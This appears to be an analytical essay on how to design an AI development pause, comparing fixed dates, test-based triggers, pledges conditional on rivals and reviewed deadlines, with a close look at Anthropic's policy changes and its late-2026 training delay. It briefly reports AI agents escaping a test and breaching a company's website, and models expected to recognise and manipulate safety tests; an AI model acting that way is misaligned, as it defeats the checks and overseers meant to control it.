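Chinese companies have repeatedly bought AI hardware before American export controls could stop them. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four large internet companies had ordered about $5 billion of Nvidia's AI chips, including about $4 billion for delivery in 2024. In October the US government announced that it would ban sales of these chips to China in about a month. Less than a week later, it told Nvidia that the ban applied immediately. The companies could use the chips that had already arrived, but rushing to order more did not help if the chips could not be delivered in time.

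High-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips at high speed, remained available for longer. The Taipei Times (2024) reported in August that Huawei, Baidu and several start-ups had been stockpiling it from Samsung since early that year because they expected new controls. One source said that China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. That share includes some memory the companies would have bought anyway, so it doesn't measure how much they stockpiled.

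Officials were expected to announce U.S. export controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in August but did not do so until December, which gave buyers four more months. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* says that Chinese firms had been able to buy massive volumes of the memory before then. Digital Watch's *Chinese firms stockpile HBM chips amid US export restrictions* says they concentrated on an older type because the most advanced one was scarce.

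As with the British government's coal, a stockpile of memory also weakens the other side's leverage.

### The case for naming a day

In June 2026 a post on Katja Grace's blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, argued that pausing AI development as soon as possible is simpler and more robust than agreeing to pause later and then trying to pick just the right moment. The post disagreed with people who want to pause at some point, but not yet. Some of them hope to have the most advanced AI possible to help with safety research during the pause. Others think the public will tolerate a pause of only a few months and don't want to use it up too soon, or fear a backlash if a pause begins and no danger appears. Some think that today's models aren't dangerous.

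A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the post had overlooked a third option, agreeing now on a future date. If the date is already fixed, nobody has to judge the right moment. An immediate pause is also impossible in practice, because a company can't safely stop all its training runs instantly. It has to decide what to save, reassign staff and deal with customers who are expecting new models.

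The reader also thought that "as soon as possible" would be a poor basis for an agreement. Each lab would have a reason to take its time, and the others could not easily tell whether it was acting in good faith. If they agreed to stop within two weeks, everyone would know on the fifteenth day who had complied.

An announced start date also lets rival labs stop on the same day, so neither has to go first and lose ground. If one lab stopped today and its rival followed a month later, the first lab would lose a month's progress relative to its rival, and it would have stopped with no assurance that the rival would follow at all.

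The reader suggested that labs could settle on a date if Anthropic promised to pause all training runs by the end of September 2026, on the condition that OpenAI committed to pausing its most advanced ones by then. The date was arbitrary, but once one lab had named it publicly, each would have a reason to expect the other to choose it too. Game theorists call such an option a Schelling point.

Another objection was that labs would respond to an agreed date by borrowing heavily against future earnings, hiring staff and buying as much computing power as they could before it arrived. One reply was that they probably couldn't do this under growing public pressure, because many of their employees worry about safety and would not want to be seen joining a last-minute race. That may be too hopeful, because employees who expected a pause might feel better about working hard until then.

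The September proposal would have given labs about three months, which is too short to build a large data centre but long enough to move existing chips into training. If labs had worked 25% faster, they would have gained about three weeks of progress. Labs with new data centres already nearing completion could have gained more. People who want the most advanced AI available during a pause might welcome some of this extra progress, but researchers would have had less time to learn how to use it safely.

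### Short notice and early baselines

These arguments favour giving labs only as much notice as they need to stop properly. For companies that agree among themselves, that might be a few weeks. An enforceable pause would need more notice, because inspectors would need access to data centres and a way to recognise a forbidden training run. If labs work 25% faster during the notice period, each extra month of notice cancels out about a week of the pause, so the improvement in inspection would have to make up for at least that loss.

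Delaying the official announcement may not shorten the notice rivals get. Fishing near the Phoenix Islands increased when people first heard a closure was possible, and chip buyers acted on reports of controls that officials hadn't yet published. If public negotiations over an AI pause took a year, labs would have a year to rush, even if the agreement took effect the day after it was reached.

A baseline that uses years before the announcement can remove some of the reward for rushing. Under the sulphur dioxide law, the government allocated pollution allowances to the first group of power plants according to how much fuel they had used between 1985 and 1987, so a plant could not get a larger allowance by burning extra coal in 1991. If the government had used the years just before the cap began, plants would have had a reason to burn as much as they could.

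North Carolina's woodpecker programme, Safe Harbor, also uses a baseline. According to News From The States, officials count the woodpeckers on a property when its owner joins, and the owner has to maintain only that number. If more arrive, the owner can cut down their trees after giving 60 days' notice, so he doesn't need to cut the pines before the birds come. In *Forest Management under the Endangered Species Act*, Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting in the 1990s, when Safe Harbor began. But they used a different survey for that decade, and officials had already relaxed the rules in other ways, so the baseline may be only part of the reason.

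An AI agreement could similarly set a baseline date before the talks began and, during the pause, bar each lab from using any model trained with more computing power than its largest model on that date. A lab that rushed to finish a bigger model would have to leave it unused for six months. It would still keep the chips it had bought and whatever its researchers had learned, so the rule would reduce the incentive to rush but not remove it. Labs that were behind on the baseline date would object to being held to that level, and inspectors would need reliable records of how much computing power each lab had used before anyone expected a pause.

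## Should an AI pause be tied to a date or to a condition?

A baseline date can limit what labs gain by rushing before a pause, but labs also need to know what will end the pause. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological risk, asked all AI labs to immediately pause, for at least six months, the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signers included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, according to MIT Technology Review's *What's changed since the "pause AI" letter six months ago?* (2023).

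### Six months, and then what?

In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the organisers said they believed that the labs would like a pause but felt they had to keep up with one another. In their view, a public commitment by all the labs would relieve this pressure and give them time to agree on how to proceed more safely. The organisers thought six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but admitted it was also too short to set up the government oversight they wanted.

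Their precedent, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, better supports tying a pause to a condition than to a date. Scientists had halted some experiments until the hazards could be assessed, not for a set number of months, and at the conference they agreed on safety rules for resuming them.

Critics asked what would happen when the six months ended. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* predicted that people would disagree about whether to extend the pause, lift it or adopt different rules, and that companies could not plan their hiring or research until this was settled. *Pause For Thought*, a survey of a debate about AI pauses held later in 2023, reports that the organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter.

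One reason was that labs might need more than six months to prepare their next big training run. A lab that planned to start one in October could honour a pause from March to September without changing its plans. Another was that chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI might advance in one jump when training resumed. This objection is stronger against a long pause than a short one. If the computing power a given budget buys doubles every two years, labs could buy about 19% more after six months and twice as much after two years.

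A known end date also creates the last-round problem that makes truces collapse. The words "at least" in the letter reduced this problem slightly, because rivals knew only the earliest date on which the others might resume.

The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly, but Brookings doubted that any American agency had clear authority to impose one. Brookings also thought that officials would rarely detect cheating without a whistleblower, because the data and computing power used for a forbidden training run have many permitted uses. No leading lab paused. By September more than 30,000 people had signed the letter, and the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) discussed what governments should do next.

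Other proposals change what starts a pause, what ends it, or both.

| Design | Who can verify it | Who can manipulate it | What a rival learns | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | Anyone can check the date, but only inspectors can check for training | A lab that reschedules its training runs or disputes which ones count | When the others will resume | Training resumes, whatever anyone has learned |
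| Trigger based on tests | Whoever has access to the model | The lab, if it chooses or interprets the tests | That a lab has a model of a certain ability | The lab resumes when it can show that its safeguards are adequate |
| Pledge that depends on rivals | Each lab has to check all the others | Any lab that refuses, or pretends to comply | How willing the others are, if it believes them | One departure frees everyone |
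| Date with a review | Reviewers, if labs give them access | Whoever likes the default and can stall the review | The earliest end date and what evidence will matter | The default applies unless the reviewers or parties change it |

### Letting a test decide

Supporters of conditional pauses in the 2023 debate wanted labs to stop when a model showed a dangerous ability. One suggestion was to test whether a model could copy itself and keep running without human help. A lab might have to pause if the model completed 80% of the necessary steps with 80% reliability, and could continue once it had good evidence that the danger would not arise.

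This would start the pause later than the open letter would have, when safety researchers would have more capable models to study. People might also support a longer pause once they had seen evidence of danger. Labs could agree to the rule more easily, because they would not have to give up anything they were already doing.

*Pause For Thought* describes a related plan, the "surgical pause", in which the leading side stops just before AI becomes dangerous and resumes just before its rival catches up. If the United States were two years ahead of China, it could pause for slightly less than two years. But the plan gives the rival a reason to hide its progress. If China seemed two years behind but was only one year behind, the United States would resume almost a year behind China.

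A test avoids that problem, but its result may be unclear. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models knew enough biology to pass most of the quick tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that they posed little risk of helping someone make a weapon. But passing those tests was not strong evidence of high risk either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. It added safeguards as a precaution, but acknowledged that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies to act.

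A lab that wants to continue can exploit such uncertainty. Suppose four independent tests each have an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous model. If the lab has to stop when any one of them detects danger, the model will get through less than 1% of the time. If it has to stop only when all four do, the model will get through 59% of the time. Whoever decides how to combine the results therefore largely decides whether there will be a pause. The models may also interfere, since Anthropic expects them to become better at recognising and manipulating tests.

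An outside judge would have less reason than the labs to favour continuing. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body that would receive new models 30 days before launch, and said that labs could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*. Testing before launch protects the public, but by then the lab has already trained the model and may be using it for its own research. A trigger meant to prevent this would require tests during training.

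A pause triggered by a condition can also lead some rivals to hurry. If a lab announces that it has stopped because its model can now automate research, its competitors learn that this is possible and roughly how far ahead the lab is. They don't learn when the lab will resume, so they can't plan around that date.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

Many labs say they can't stop while others continue. In March 2026 the group Stop the AI Race planned protests in San Francisco with one demand, that every lab's chief executive commit to pausing if every other lab did the same. SFist's *A 'Stop the AI Race' Rally and Protest Planned Saturday* (2026) quotes the group as saying that Hassabis had already been open to such a pause at Davos in January, and that Amodei had said he would "figure something out" if only he and Hassabis were in the race.

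Observer's *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration* (2026) reports that Amodei said at Davos he couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that Hassabis said a slowdown would need coordination. The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic called for a way to slow or pause development, but warned that a company slowing alone could make things less safe if less cautious ones carried on.

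In July, 1,171 people at leading AI companies described the same problem in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers said that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacked the tools to slow down together. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) noted the fear that an American slowdown would let China take the lead.

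In September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. But the leaders' proposals relied on cooperation between companies and to some extent on regulation, as the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) noted. Amodei's one commitment that did not depend on anyone else was to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

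Defenders of a pledge to pause only if rivals do too argue that a lab can make it without risking its lead. For the same reason, the pledge is weak evidence that the lab is willing to pause. A chief executive who is sure that at least one competitor will refuse can promise to join a universal pause without expecting ever to have to stop. Paying for inspectors, or stopping for a month first, would be better evidence.

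Such pledges can also fail to produce a pause even if every lab is sincere. Suppose two labs each promise to stop if the other does. If both keep training, neither has broken its promise. They also need a shared start date, like the one the LessWrong reader proposed.

Requiring every lab to join makes the pledge fragile. Suppose there are ten labs, each with an independent 90% chance of joining. All ten will join only 35% of the time. If the pledge needs only eight, the pause will go ahead 93% of the time, but one or two labs may keep training. That might be tolerable if they are far behind, but not if one of them is in the lead. In practice the decisions would not be independent, since a refusal by a large lab would probably lead others to refuse too.

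The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* argues that even after everyone has joined, a freeze fails as soon as one party suspects another of cheating. Each party has to give up an advantage now without being able to confirm that its rivals are doing the same. Inspections would therefore have to convince an anxious competitor that its rivals are complying, which is harder than catching most cheats.

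Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes that the United States pause AI research first, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing its lead. The pause would shrink that lead even if China never cooperated, so China might take it more seriously than a conditional promise. But China would also know that refusing to negotiate might let it narrow the gap by several months before the pause ended.

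### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows what can happen to a conditional commitment when the company that made it can rewrite it. Anthropic (2023) adopted the first version on 19 September 2023, three days before the open letter's six months were up. The company said the policy "implicitly requires" it to pause training temporarily if its models outgrew its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. It had not yet written the safeguards needed for the most capable models, but it promised to define each safety level before it reached the one below.

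Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But it replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement that the company make a case that a model was still far enough from a dangerous threshold. This let Anthropic use better tests as they appeared, but made it harder for outsiders to say when the company had to stop. In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

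The policy led Anthropic to activate stricter safeguards in May 2025, including software that blocks requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The company also credits the policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months. If that is right, the policy had some leverage over rivals even though it never made them pause.

On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitment to pause unilaterally. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic gave three reasons: its tests had not produced clear answers, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and it might be unable to meet the strictest requirements without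 government help. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, includes two promises to delay that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to having one, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own precautions at least match theirs.

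Neither promise applies if even one competitor is close behind and careless, which may be the most likely case. Anthropic would also have to judge its rivals' progress and safety from outside, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to do so. Since April 2026, Anthropic's policy has included a statement that it may also pause in other circumstances, but the company would decide whether to do so.

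Dropping the commitment damaged trust in similar commitments. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its word, and that some now considered all such commitments by AI labs worthless. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it made the change openly. Still, a rival considering a burdensome promise in return for Anthropic's had reason to expect that Anthropic's might not last.

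In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposes a general halt, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. In the same essay, he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, which Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. So the company was willing to hold back in some ways without waiting for its rivals.

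### The Federal Reserve's date and its threshold

Within sixteen months, the US central bank, the Federal Reserve, tried tying its interest-rate guidance both to a date and to a condition. After the 2008 financial crisis it had cut its main interest rate almost to zero, and it wanted people to expect low rates for a long time so that they would borrow and spend more. On 9 August 2011 it said that economic conditions would probably justify very low rates "at least through mid-2013".

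The Federal Reserve's date was simple, but people could take it either as a promise to help the economy or as a forecast that the economy would stay weak, which was a reason to spend less. The Fed later moved it to late 2014, and then to mid-2015.

In December 2012 the Federal Reserve replaced the date in its interest rate guidance with a condition. It expected to keep rates very low at least as long as unemployment stayed above 6.5% and inflation was under control. Unemployment was then close to 8%, and the Federal Reserve said the new guidance was consistent with its earlier date. People now knew what officials were watching, so they could revise their own estimates of when rates would rise as news arrived.

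But many people were tempted to treat 6.5% as the point when rates would rise. The chairman, Ben Bernanke, repeatedly explained that it was a threshold for considering an increase, not a trigger for one. In mid-2013, when he talked about slowing the bank's bond purchases, investors began to expect an earlier rise in rates, although the threshold had not changed.

Unemployment then fell faster than Federal Reserve officials had expected. In December 2013 they said that rates would probably stay low well after unemployment fell below 6.5%, and in March 2014, when it was 6.7%, they dropped the 6.5% threshold. They didn't raise rates until December 2015, when unemployment was 5%. A separate government agency measured unemployment, so the Federal Reserve couldn't have manipulated the figure, but it could still decide that the figure no longer meant what it had expected. An AI lab that sets its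 own threshold and also runs the tests has even more freedom.

The comparison is limited because investors were not bargaining with the Federal Reserve. Both sides wanted investors to predict its decision correctly. Investors had no concession to withhold until mid-2013, and no reason to make unemployment look higher than it was. A rival AI lab might withhold a concession until a set date, or misrepresent whether a condition had been met. So the episode shows how people can misread a date or a condition, but not which gives more leverage.

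### A date with a review

A pause can also have a date on which someone must decide whether to continue it. For example, labs could agree to stop training for six months and have reviewers examine their safeguards in the fifth month. Rivals would know the earliest day training could resume, but not whether it would.

Such an agreement needs a default in case the reviewers or the labs can't agree, and the default affects leverage because it is what each side gets if talks fail. Suppose two labs are deciding whether to extend a pause. An extension would be worth 30 to the first, which is behind on safety research, and would leave the second 10 worse off. If the pause ends unless both agree to extend it, the first lab needs the second's consent. Extending gains them 20 in total, and to split that equally, the first has to give the second something worth 20, such as computing power. If the pause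 continues unless both agree to end it, the first gets its extension without giving anything.

The lab that prefers the default also has a reason to delay the review. It might hand over its records late or dispute the reviewers' methods until time runs out. The agreement could reduce this risk by naming the tests in advance and counting a missing record as a failed test. Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its risk reports would be a useful starting point, since they exclude anyone with a financial interest in the company. But those reviewers only comment on Anthropic's reasoning, and reviewers of a pause would need the power to decide.

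If the pause ends automatically, a lab that wants to resume can wait for the fight over extension that Brookings predicted. If it continues automatically, it may never end. *Pause For Thought* cites Matthew Barnett's warning that some supposedly temporary moratoria, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests, became permanent. A compromise would be a single automatic extension of three months if the review is unfinished. A lab could then gain at most three months by stalling, though its rivals would know they might have to wait nine months instead of six.

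## What did Anthropic's announced training delay change?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model until January and would wait longer if its safety work fell short. The January date is subject to a review that Anthropic carries out itself, and no other lab had agreed to slow down with it.

### From September's essay to January's date

Amodei had made the general case for slowing AI development on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had become more cautious because AI was becoming able to improve itself and a swarm of AI agents had breached another company's website, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. The agents were OpenAI's and had escaped from a test. Days before the essay, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned and accused Anthropic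 and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", as ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

The essay appeared at 10 a.m. By 7 p.m. Musk, Altman and Hassabis had all voiced support, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Musk runs SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, and Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind. They had agreed to little. Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, not halting training. The Los Angeles Times reported that Altman expected progress to remain rapid, but slower than it could be. Hassabis said the details still needed work.

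Anthropic first disclosed a delay on 26 October, in the filing for its stock market listing. It had delayed pretraining a new model for more than a month to guard against theft, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of data. It produces a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that such pauses could postpone revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

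The company's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, in the second part of his essay, Amodei said that pretraining would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

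Smaller research projects continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees into safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others.

Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. Anthropic may still use the model for safety and security research. He called the waiting period an experiment and asked Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days and to let an agency extend that period.

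The delay is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors without human involvement. It gives researchers time to study each model before it helps build the next. AI already speeds up model development. In early November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the speedup to help from AI.

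### Whom the dates bind

Anthropic promised to delay training by at least six weeks and forecast that it would start in January. Starting in March would not break the promise, because Amodei said that he might extend the delay. Starting too early would break it, but outsiders would struggle to notice because Anthropic has not published the original start date. For example, a run that begins on 1 January would be six weeks late only if Anthropic had planned to begin by 20 November.

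Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and nobody outside will see the run begin. A union's promise to strike on 1 March is much easier to check, since anyone can go to the factory gates and look. The blog still accepts that something moved, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. That risk supports Anthropic's account of what it had already decided in October, but does little to hold the company to January.

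Starting late could hurt Anthropic's competitive position. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said they are also rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If the delay set Anthropic back by the full six weeks and Chinese labs kept going, it would use up 12% to 23% of a lead of that size.

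Starting early would expose a more capable model to thieves before its protection was ready. Anthropic might also lose some trust if employees objected publicly, as Coxon had. Investors seem less likely to punish an early start, since they would get the next product sooner.

Investors did not punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, but this is poor evidence that investors liked the delay, because MSCI was adding the company to its stock indexes at that day's close, which forced some funds to buy.

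Anthropic's delay doesn't hurt OpenAI or Google and may help them catch up, so they don't need it to end. The shop owner in the earlier example wanted the boycott to end because it was costing him money. Amodei also attached no demand to the delay, so the other labs had nothing to concede. Any leverage it gives Anthropic has to come from people who can put pressure on those labs, such as customers, recruits and legislators.

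The late announcement had one advantage. The delay had probably begun by the time Amodei named November and January, so rivals couldn't use advance notice to rush ahead before it started. But this also meant they couldn't stop on the same day as Anthropic.

A legal waiting period, by contrast, would apply to every leading American developer, so a lab that obeyed would not fall behind others that did the same. It would also start when a lab finished training a model, a date rivals could not know far in advance.

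Labs could still try to avoid triggering the required wait. Suppose the law covered only models at least 10% better than the last one, by some agreed measure. A lab could release three updates that were each 4% better, for a total improvement of about 12%, without having to wait. It could also keep a model in training for longer and use unfinished versions for research. The agency would have to decide what counted as a new model and when its training had ended.

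### How much time the delays buy

The day after Amodei's essay came out, Lifland published estimates from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. The group modelled how long each step would delay certain AI abilities.

| Step | Who has to follow it | Estimated delay (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks late | Anthropic | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
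| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Anthropic | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Every leading developer, if Congress agrees | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5–5 months for nearly all white-collar work |

The first figure is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. When the run starts in January, it can use whatever the company has learned in the meantime, so the new model may be better than the one it would have started in November. Lifland thinks the figure is slightly too low. If it is roughly right, Anthropic has given up much less than six weeks of its technical lead, although it could still lose customers by releasing later.

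The estimate for the 14-day wait assumes that the practice continues while AI takes over AI research. The estimate for the longer wait assumes that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Lifland calls this generous because Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. Both sets of figures come from simulations whose outcomes vary widely.

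In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish writer Olle Häggström (2026) uses a simpler calculation and gets a larger total delay from the 14-day wait. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude between the start of self-improvement and a loss of human control, so the waits add up to 84 days. But he assumes for the sake of argument that no progress happens during a wait, whereas a lab would keep working with its previous model.

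Suppose the previous model makes researchers twice as fast as they would be unaided, and the new one would make them three times as fast. In 14 days with the old model they do 28 days' worth of unaided work, when they could have done 42. They then need just under five days with the new model to make up the difference, so a 14-day wait sets them back by less than five days. In general, a wait of *W* days costs

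*W* × (1 − old speed / new speed).

If each of six generations made research 50% faster than the one before, the six waits would delay a lab by 28 days in total. With gains of 10%, the total delay would be less than eight days. A waiting period therefore slows a lab most when each new model is much better at research than the last, which is also when Amodei thinks the danger is greatest.

The forecasts also depend on how soon AI will be able to do all this research, and informed people disagree about that. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of full automation in 2027 at a little below half, lower than the AI Futures Project's estimate.

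### Who followed

OpenAI published its own proposal the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each threshold of ability. OpenAI's chief scientist had outlined the idea on 22 November, so the proposal was not simply a response to Anthropic's delay.

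OpenAI's proposal contained no date. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it also didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. OpenAI wanted the labs to agree on standards among themselves, while Amodei wanted a law.

OpenAI had already slowed down once, in September, when it stopped training and testing its strongest models while it worked on safety and security. It said this came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). It also complained that it has to make such decisions without knowing how careful its rivals are. So two leading rivals each held back within a few months, and each accepted the competitive disadvantage separately. They might have needed legal advice before stopping together,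 since it is unclear whether competition law allows labs to coordinate their pace.

Google's message that day was about catching up. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over from Hassabis as head of Google DeepMind in August, told the *Financial Times* that being at the frontier was "priority zero", as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He said that self-improvement had sped up the company's work and that people would keep overseeing it. He probably gave the interview before he could have read Amodei's essay, but he described the risk a slower lab faces. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), he said that people were willing to change platforms when they saw one that worked better.

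President Trump had rejected a slowdown in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House does not seem to have answered the second essay. Some members of Congress wanted to go further than Amodei. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded that "laws are better" than blog posts and promoted his and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligent AI. Amodei's waiting period had no sponsor or bill text.

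China's response also dates from September. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called the first essay a "Cold War playbook" and that the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Chinese government does not seem to have commented on the delay itself.

By early December, no other lab appears to have matched the delay or the 14-day wait. Less than a week had passed, so this is weak evidence that none will. OpenAI matched Amodei's September promise about outside evaluators within hours, but that promise did not require a lab to give up any training time.

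### The argument over acting alone

Amodei hopes Anthropic can lead by example, which he calls the "race to the top". Mowshowitz quotes his explanation in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies usually become much more interested in the practice.

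Mowshowitz likes this method but doubts the wider strategy. He thinks that Anthropic also gives others a reason to race towards more powerful AI by competing at the frontier, and that even its best practices are far from adequate. The method may suit some practices better than others, because a candidate can easily find out whether a lab has outside evaluators but has to take the lab's word about when it meant to start a training run.

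How much Anthropic can slow down alone depends partly on China. In September Amodei wrote that the lead of American companies limits how much democracies can slow down, because slowing by more than that would let Chinese projects pull ahead. He also thought that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, according to Business Standard. A lead of six to 12 months provides at most one extra year. Any more time would have to come from slowing China down or reaching an agreement with it.

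Amodei backs three bills meant to restrain China's progress. He has also suggested that governments could agree on a speed limit for AI self-improvement, and argues that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast." But he thinks such a limit would be harder to negotiate than a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years, so he considers an agreement with China close to essential. He therefore wants the United States to pause first, as a signal to China. In Fearon's terms, a pause would sink far more costs than a late training run does. It would also be harder for Beijing to dismiss as a plan to hold China back, since only American labs would have stopped. But like Anthropic's delay, a pause would impress China only if Chinese officials could tell that it was happening.

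Häggström argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whether or not other labs do the same. He objects that Amodei wants a delay of 60 to 90 days from everyone but will do only 14 days alone. Amodei argues that stopping would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. They disagree about whether Anthropic could do more good by staying at the frontier than by leaving it, and a six-week delay can't settle that.

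David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspects a commercial motive. In October 2025, when he was the White House's AI adviser, he accused an Anthropic co-founder of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Albergotti (2025) reported in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Regulatory capture means companies getting rules that suit them and burden their competitors. After the September essay, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know this was another attempt at capture.

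By that test, the delay counts somewhat in Anthropic's favour. It also went a little beyond what the company had told investors a month earlier. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that, apart from the evaluators, pacing would have to apply across the industry, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors.

However, Tech Trenches argues that a company which has just raised $81 billion can afford tests, evaluators and waiting periods more easily than a smaller lab trying to reach the frontier. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, also objected in September to letting a few powerful labs write the rules. Tech Trenches also describes a draft bill, leaked in October, that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the draft, the government could ask a judge to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of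 more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state laws.

In November Amodei took a tougher position, asking for agencies that could block training and for states to remain free to go further in most areas. He also said complying with the new rules should not protect a company from being sued. Those demands would burden Anthropic as well as its rivals, which makes the charge of regulatory capture less convincing if the company lobbies for them. Albergotti, who has spent years judging companies' claims, thought in 2025 that Anthropic's leaders were sincere, but they could still favour rules their company can easily afford to follow.

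### What outsiders could check

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Outsiders could neither predict nor verify Anthropic's delay. An evaluator could help by comparing the training schedule that predates the decision with the computing logs from January and publishing the dates from both.

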